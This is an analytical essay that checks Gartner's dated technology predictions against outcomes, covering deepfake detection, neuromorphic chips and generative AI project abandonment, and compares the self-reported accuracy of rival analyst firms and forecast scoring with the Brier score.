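Gartner did better with its October 2017 prediction that by 2020 AI would create fake content, or "counterfeit reality", faster than AI could detect it. In 2020 Facebook published the results of a contest to build software that recognises deepfakes, videos in which AI has altered or replaced a person's face or voice. The best program was right about 83 percent of the time on the public test videos, but only about 65 percent on videos the contestants had never seen. A social network that relied on it would have missed many fakes or wrongly flagged many real videos.

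Deepfakes remained hard to detect after the deadline. In 2025 researchers tested open-source detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that had circulated online the year before. The detectors' scores on a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake were 45 to 50 percent lower than on older test collections. Detectors learn the traces that particular generators leave, so they tend to do worse when people start using new generators. Commercial detectors did better than open-source detectors, but not as well as human experts.

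The outcome clause therefore held, and the prediction is a hit. It deserves only modest credit because Gartner quoted Plummer in the same release as saying that detection "currently lags behind" creation, so Gartner was predicting that the situation of 2017 would last three more years. Detection could have caught up in that time, but this was a much safer prediction than that employment of disabled people would triple.

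### The digital wall

In October 2020 Gartner predicted that by 2025 traditional computing would "hit a digital wall", forcing a shift to "new paradigms such as neuromorphic computing". Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain, with artificial neurons that exchange brief pulses and use little energy when idle. In 2025 they were still mostly a research technology, and Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest neuromorphic systems, was a research prototype.

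The headline alone looks like a miss, but in the text below it Gartner argued that general-purpose processors would become increasingly unsuitable for AI. It listed three possible short-term alternatives, "extreme parallelism, DNN-on-a chip or neuromorphic computing". Extreme parallelism means doing many calculations at once, and DNN-on-a-chip means circuits built to run deep neural networks, the kind of software behind most modern AI.

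The first two alternatives describe the AI boom quite well. Companies trained and ran large AI models mainly on graphics processors, which perform thousands of simple calculations at once, and on chips designed for neural networks. Anyone who read the whole passage in 2020 and invested in such hardware would have done well.

But neither alternative was new. Researchers had been training neural networks on graphics processors for years, and phone makers had been selling phones with neural-network circuits since 2017. Computing continued an existing trend and did not reach a limit that only a new kind of machine could overcome. The prediction seems partly right, since AI did outgrow general-purpose processors but the shift to brain-like chips did not happen.

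### Recorded conversations at work

In the same 2020 list, Gartner predicted that by 2025 employers would record and analyse 75 percent of conversations at work. It was right about the direction, as video-meeting services now offer automatic transcripts and summaries, and office workers exchange many messages that their employers can store and search. Gartner explicitly included messaging platforms, which makes the target easier to reach than with speech alone.

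Employer surveys can't confirm or refute the number because they generally count companies that use monitoring or transcription software, not conversations. A proper test would need a count of all conversations, including unrecorded ones, which nobody has.

Still, 75 percent looks much too high. If more than a quarter of conversations at work are face to face and unrecorded, the prediction fails, even if employers store all the rest. Nurses, cooks, builders and shop assistants do much of their talking that way. The forecast is more plausible for people who work remotely, but Gartner did not limit it to them.

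The prediction also included analysing the recordings, and the law restricts some kinds of analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice recordings. The EU's ban now covers such analysis of employees, which is different from summarising what they said in a meeting.

### The verdicts

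| Prediction | Deadline | Measure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices know more about a person's emotions than the family does | 2022 | None | Uncheckable |
| Emotion detection is common in personal devices (implied) | 2022 | Products on the market, no count of devices | Miss |
| Emotion identification influences over half of online advertisements | 2024 | Known advertising methods, no count of advertisements | Miss as Gartner described it |
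| 20 million fewer US emergency department visits | 2023 | About 130 million in 2018, 155.4 million in 2022 | Miss |
| Three times as many people with disabilities in work | 2023 | US employment rate of 19.3% in 2019, 22.5% in 2023 | Miss |
| Self-regulating bodies oversee AI designers in four G7 countries | 2023 | Bodies with authority over designers | Miss |
| AI creates fake content faster than AI can detect it | 2020 | Best program in 2020 contest about 65% accurate on unseen videos | Hit, but already true in 2017 |
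| A "digital wall" forces a shift to new kinds of computing | 2025 | Chips used for AI | Partly right |
| Employers record and analyse 75 percent of conversations at work | 2025 | None | Uncheckable, but probably too high |

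## How Gartner, journalists and rival analysts have kept score

Gartner has claimed a much higher accuracy rate for its predictions than its AI predictions achieved in the table above. In October 2016 Daryl Plummer told a Gartner conference that the company's predictions had been 78 percent accurate, a figure that IT World Canada reported covered the years since 2010. CMO Australia's *Gartner's 10 strategic predictions for 2017….and beyond* also reported the claim, but neither outlet said how many predictions Gartner had counted or who decided which ones had come true. Every item on the list in Gartner (2015) had a deadline of 2018 or later, so Gartner must have left out recent predictions or judged them early.

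In 1997 Gartner's staff reviewed 400 of the company's "strategic planning assumptions" from 1992, which is still its term for the dated predictions in its client reports. They judged 71 percent of them accurate, according to Computerworld Australia's *Then and now... do IT analysts ever get it right?* Accuracy was highest for platforms and operating systems, at 73 percent, and lowest for business applications and their development, at 68 percent. The sample was large, but Gartner was judging its own predictions.

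Gartner has also sold reviews of its old predictions. The personal blog post *Successful Predictions* (2008) quotes the summary of one from December 2007, in which Gartner admitted that many predictions had "described an event correctly" but been much too optimistic about the timing. The blogger found two such four-page reviews, priced at $95 and $195, and bought neither. DevX's *Hey Gartner, Where's Your Dog Food?* later said that analyst firms "rarely go back over past predictions". That was too harsh on Gartner, though an outsider could easily have missed such expensive reviews.

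Some recent Predicts reports include a section called "A Look Back". *Predicts 2025* (Krensky, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Gartner deliberately picked predictions "from opposite ends of the scale", one largely right and one wrong. The copy on a software vendor's website contains only the wrong one, a forecast that by 2025 AI would turn 90 percent of the people who use analytics content into creators of it. In February 2025, when the forecast arguably had ten months left to run, Gartner candidly conceded that the true share was "nowhere near 90%". However, a review that always picks one success and one failure will show a 50 percent hit rate regardless of the real rate.

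### A conceded miss and a list of successes

In 2015 Gartner predicted that by 2020 smart agents would "facilitate 40 percent of mobile interactions". These agents were to be virtual assistants that would learn a person's habits and eventually act for them. For *A Look Back at Early 2020 Marketing and Customer Experience Predictions*, an article for the trade site CMSWire, Nicastro asked Gartner how the prediction had turned out. Jason Wong, a Gartner vice president, said it had not come true. Companies had mainly put chatbots on websites, usually alongside human staff.

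Wong blamed poor training data, a shortage of skilled people and the difficulty of carrying out transactions in ordinary language. Many trial chatbots only gave out information, but a chatbot in regular use must be able to act in a company's other systems, for example to change an order. Connecting chatbots to those systems and maintaining the models took heavy investment.

Wong didn't estimate the actual share of mobile interactions. The closest figure came from a Gartner survey of customer-service leaders who had added new channels since 2017. Of these, 22.5 percent had added chatbots and 39.5 percent had added web chat with live staff. The survey counted companies rather than conversations on phones, but Gartner had no reason to concede the miss if it could have defended the prediction. The article covers six predictions, only one of them Gartner's, so it can't be used to calculate Gartner's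 hit rate.

By contrast, *Top Technology Predictions That Came True in 2020* (Montgomery, 2020) lists three Gartner predictions, all successes. Software Advice, a site that helps businesses choose software, published the article on 4 March 2020, with nearly ten months of the year left. Gartner had bought Software Advice in 2014, which gave the site a reason to present Gartner's record favourably, and the article doesn't mention the connection.

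One of the three predictions was that 100 million consumers would shop in augmented reality, which adds computer images to a view of the real world. Plummer had expected shops to hand out headsets at the door, according to IT World Canada. Montgomery's main evidence was that he had tried on virtual lipstick in Amazon's phone app, which shows that the technology existed but not how many people used it. The evidence was better for the prediction that more than half of online sellers would use marketplaces. In one survey, 54 percent of 500 brands sold on Amazon, but a company that sells marketplace technology had run the survey.

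### Abandoned generative AI projects

Gartner (2024) predicted that companies would abandon at least 30 percent of generative AI projects after proof of concept, a small trial to see whether an idea works, by the end of 2025. It named four possible causes: poor data quality, inadequate risk controls, escalating costs and unclear business value. Gartner's undated page *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* gives the share as "at least 50%" by the end of the previous year, presumably 2025, and repeats the four causes word for word.

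Gartner says it analysed hundreds of projects to identify the causes, but it doesn't explain how it arrived at 50 percent. The prediction looks correct against a rough outside check. Horwath HTL's *The GenAI abandonment landscape*, a consultancy's summary of other firms' research, cites an S&P Global survey in which companies scrapped an average of 46 percent of their generative AI trials before production.

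The prediction was also easy to get right, because nearly half of the AI projects in Gartner's own earlier surveys had never got from pilot to production. Unless generative AI did much better than earlier AI, the share of abandoned projects would pass 30 percent. The words "at least" meant that any higher figure would also count as correct, even though a company that had budgeted for a 30 percent loss would have been badly short at 50 percent. The four causes cover most of the reasons for cancelling a project.

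### Outside reviewers

In about 1998, Computerworld Australia made the most careful early attempt to check the analysts' accuracy. Its reporters collected predictions from the annual briefings of Gartner, its rival IDC and, to a lesser extent, Meta Group, on subjects such as Windows NT, Java and outsourcing. The analysts had done well on established technology such as mainframes and storage, and worse on anything new. Gartner correctly predicted that cheap "network computers" would not replace the office PC, but it also wrongly expected large companies to have a fast networking technology called ATM at every desk by 1997.

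The reporters gave no overall score because they found many predictions too cautiously worded to call clear successes or failures. They had some interest in the result, since Computerworld and IDC had the same parent company, IDG. But they also reported a failed forecast by IDC, which had predicted 25 percent growth in 1997 for shipments of Novell's server software. Those shipments fell by 9.4 percent.

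Long deadlines make this kind of check harder. Lifehacker Australia's *Gartner's Predictions for 2018 Are as Vague as Their 2017 Predictions* (2017) found that none of the ten items on Gartner's list from a year earlier was due before 2019. By the time such predictions can be tested, Gartner has published several newer lists, and reporters are usually covering those instead.

Tech Monitor asked chief information officers whether they used analysts' predictions, and the three it quotes said they relied on them little. One, a Gartner subscriber for several years, found them useful as background but never specific enough to a particular business. Another, Greg Morley of the company United Living, had bought no analyst reports in five years but said he would gladly subscribe to an independent review of where analysts had been right and wrong. The interviews show some demand for a measure of analysts'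 accuracy, though three interviews can't provide one.

In reply to Tech Monitor, Gartner said its analysts' work goes through "rigorous" peer review. That may well catch weak reasoning before publication, but predictions still need to be checked afterwards, because colleagues who read a draft in 2018 could not know how many people would go missing in 2023.

Nucleus Research, a smaller competitor, claimed the highest score. Campbell (2015), in *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge*, put the firm's accuracy at 94.2 percent, or 113 of 120 predictions over 12 years. Campbell challenged Gartner and other rivals to publish their accuracy rates, and mocked Gartner for forecasting in 2009 that Nokia's Symbian would be the leading phone operating system in 2012. The challenge was reasonable, but Campbell didn't list the 120 predictions or explain how Nucleus had graded them. Like Phil Fersht, Campbell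 was promoting a rival firm, and credited the score to Nucleus's close contact with customers.

A hobbyist's website, *How Well Did Gartner's Predictions Actually Age?*, is much more open. It rates Gartner's technology trends from 2014 to 2026 on a scale of 1 to 5, with a short explanation that readers can dispute. These trends are not dated predictions. The 2017 trend *AI and Advanced Machine Learning* gets 3, with the explanation "Right domain, completely wrong mechanism", because the breakthrough came from large language models. A 2015 trend, *Smart Machines*, also gets 3, for much the same reason.

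These deductions seem too harsh. By the site's own account, Gartner had named deep learning, neural networks and natural language processing, and a large language model is a deep neural network that processes natural language. Gartner named the right family of methods, though it didn't foresee the design that succeeded. The site also gives 3 to *Cloud/Client Architecture*, a 2014 trend it considers so vague that "almost anything validates it". The same mark can therefore mean either that Gartner was half right or that its prediction was too vague to judge.

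No one appears to have independently scored a large set of Gartner's dated predictions. Such a study may exist in the academic literature, but none of these critics cites one. The investment firm Icon Ventures came closest with *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, which concluded that two decades of Hype Cycle charts had held up "not that well".

### Forrester's public grades

Forrester, another large rival, publicly reviews its own predictions, quoting each one and giving the evidence for its grade. *Did Our Predictions For 2022 Come True?* (2022) lists four hits and three misses. *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2024?* lists three hits, two misses and one undecided, and *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* lists four hits and two misses.

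Forrester admits some large errors. It predicted that AI projects would raise productivity and creative problem-solving by 50 percent in 2024, and later wrote that it had "let our bullishness on AI cloud our judgment". But some of the hits it claims are doubtful. It also predicted that 60 percent of employees would get training in prompt engineering, the skill of writing instructions for AI. It counted this as a hit because 61 percent of information workers in its survey had received some training in using AI at work, though that could include an hour-long session on company policy.

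Another of the hits was a prediction that three out of four companies building ambitious AI agent systems on their own would fail. As evidence, Forrester cited an MIT finding that 95 percent of organisations got no return from generative AI, plus its own estimate that agents were doing about as badly. Neither figure separates companies that built their own systems from those that bought them.

Forrester reviews only some of its predictions, and each review also promotes the next set. Publishing the grades is still better than announcing only a percentage, because readers can see which grades are doubtful and change them.

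### Why the scores can't be compared

| Who graded | What they graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 1997 | 400 of its own assumptions from 1992 | 71% accurate |
| Gartner, 2016 | Its own predictions since 2010, number not given | 78% accurate |
| Nucleus Research, 2015 | 120 of its own predictions | 94.2% accurate |
| Software Advice, 2020 | Three Gartner predictions that it judged successful | 3 of 3 |
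| Forrester, for 2022, 2024 and 2025 | 19 of its own predictions | 11 hits, 7 misses, 1 undecided |

Hit rates don't show that Nucleus forecasts better than Gartner, because they give easy and hard predictions the same weight, and Nucleus may have made safer ones. Computerworld Australia pointed out that analysts can be right every time if they state the obvious in general terms.

Graders also differ in how they treat a near miss. Forrester had predicted that certain marketing measures would "spiral downward toward irrelevance". When their use fell only from 47 to 40 percent, Forrester called the result a miss "due to a technicality". SiliconANGLE (2024), a technology news site that also grades its own forecasts, holds that a good prediction should be testable a year later. It had forecast 5 percent growth in technology spending for 2025. When growth looked more like 3 to 4 percent, SiliconANGLE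 (2025) gave itself a C, which would be a miss in a count of hits and misses.

### What a proper score needs

A hit rate also takes no account of how confident the forecaster was. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, does. For each prediction it is

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it fails. At 80 percent confidence, a prediction that comes true scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one that fails scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The forecaster's result is the average over all predictions, and lower is better.

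Suppose an analyst makes ten predictions with 80 percent confidence and eight come true. The average squared error is 0.16. If only five come true, it is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 the analyst would have got by answering "50 percent" every time. An analyst who always claims 80 percent confidence needs to be right more than 65 percent of the time to do better than 0.25.

Gartner used to publish probabilities for some of its predictions, which allows them to be scored. In December 2005 it gave a "0.8 probability" to its prediction that by 2008 open-source software would compete directly with closed products in all infrastructure markets. The blogger who found the prediction thought it had failed, which would give it a Brier score of 0.64, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone with a looser definition of "directly compete" could count it as correct and score it 0.04,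 so a probability doesn't help much if the outcome is vague.

The Brier score doesn't adjust for how hard the questions are either. For a fair comparison, Gartner and its rivals would have to answer the same questions, or someone would have to compare each forecast with a simple alternative, such as assuming that nothing will change. The forecasters would also have to set the full list of questions in advance, so that nobody could drop the failures.

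### Predictions as prompts for planning

Gartner's best defence is that clients should use the predictions to prepare, not as statements of what will happen. *Top Strategic Predictions for 2019 and Beyond* (Plummer, Brethenoux and colleagues) advised clients to treat them as planning assumptions, watch for early signs of whether they were coming true, and consider those with distant deadlines less probable. *Gartner's Top Strategic Predictions for 2024 and Beyond* (McCartney, 2023) repeated the advice, and Gartner (2025) presented its newest list as "a call to action".

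This argument has some merit. A company can sensibly prepare for an event that will probably never happen, as it does when it buys fire insurance. The early signs are useful too. Gartner forecast 100 million augmented-reality shoppers by 2020, but it also predicted that one in five major retailers would begin using the technology by the end of 2017, which clients could check three years sooner.

But planners need the missing probabilities. The list for 2024 included a prediction that half of the G20's members would have monthly electricity rationing by 2026. A factory owner might buy generators if this was 80 percent likely but not if it was 10 percent likely. Knowing only that it was less probable than something sooner wouldn't be enough to decide.

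Gartner has also not stuck to this defence. Plummer claimed 78 percent accuracy at the same conference where Gartner issued the press release calling the predictions "provocative". That percentage is irrelevant if the predictions are only prompts, but if Gartner is using accuracy as a selling point, clients are entitled to see the list of predictions used to calculate it.

A warning can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. Gartner predicted in 2025 that "death by AI" legal claims would exceed 2,000 by the end of 2026 because companies had too few safeguards. If companies had responded with better safeguards and the claims had stayed rare, Gartner could fairly have called the warning useful. That argument doesn't apply to its forecasts of fewer missing people, fewer emergency visits and more disabled people in work, because nobody was trying to prevent those outcomes.
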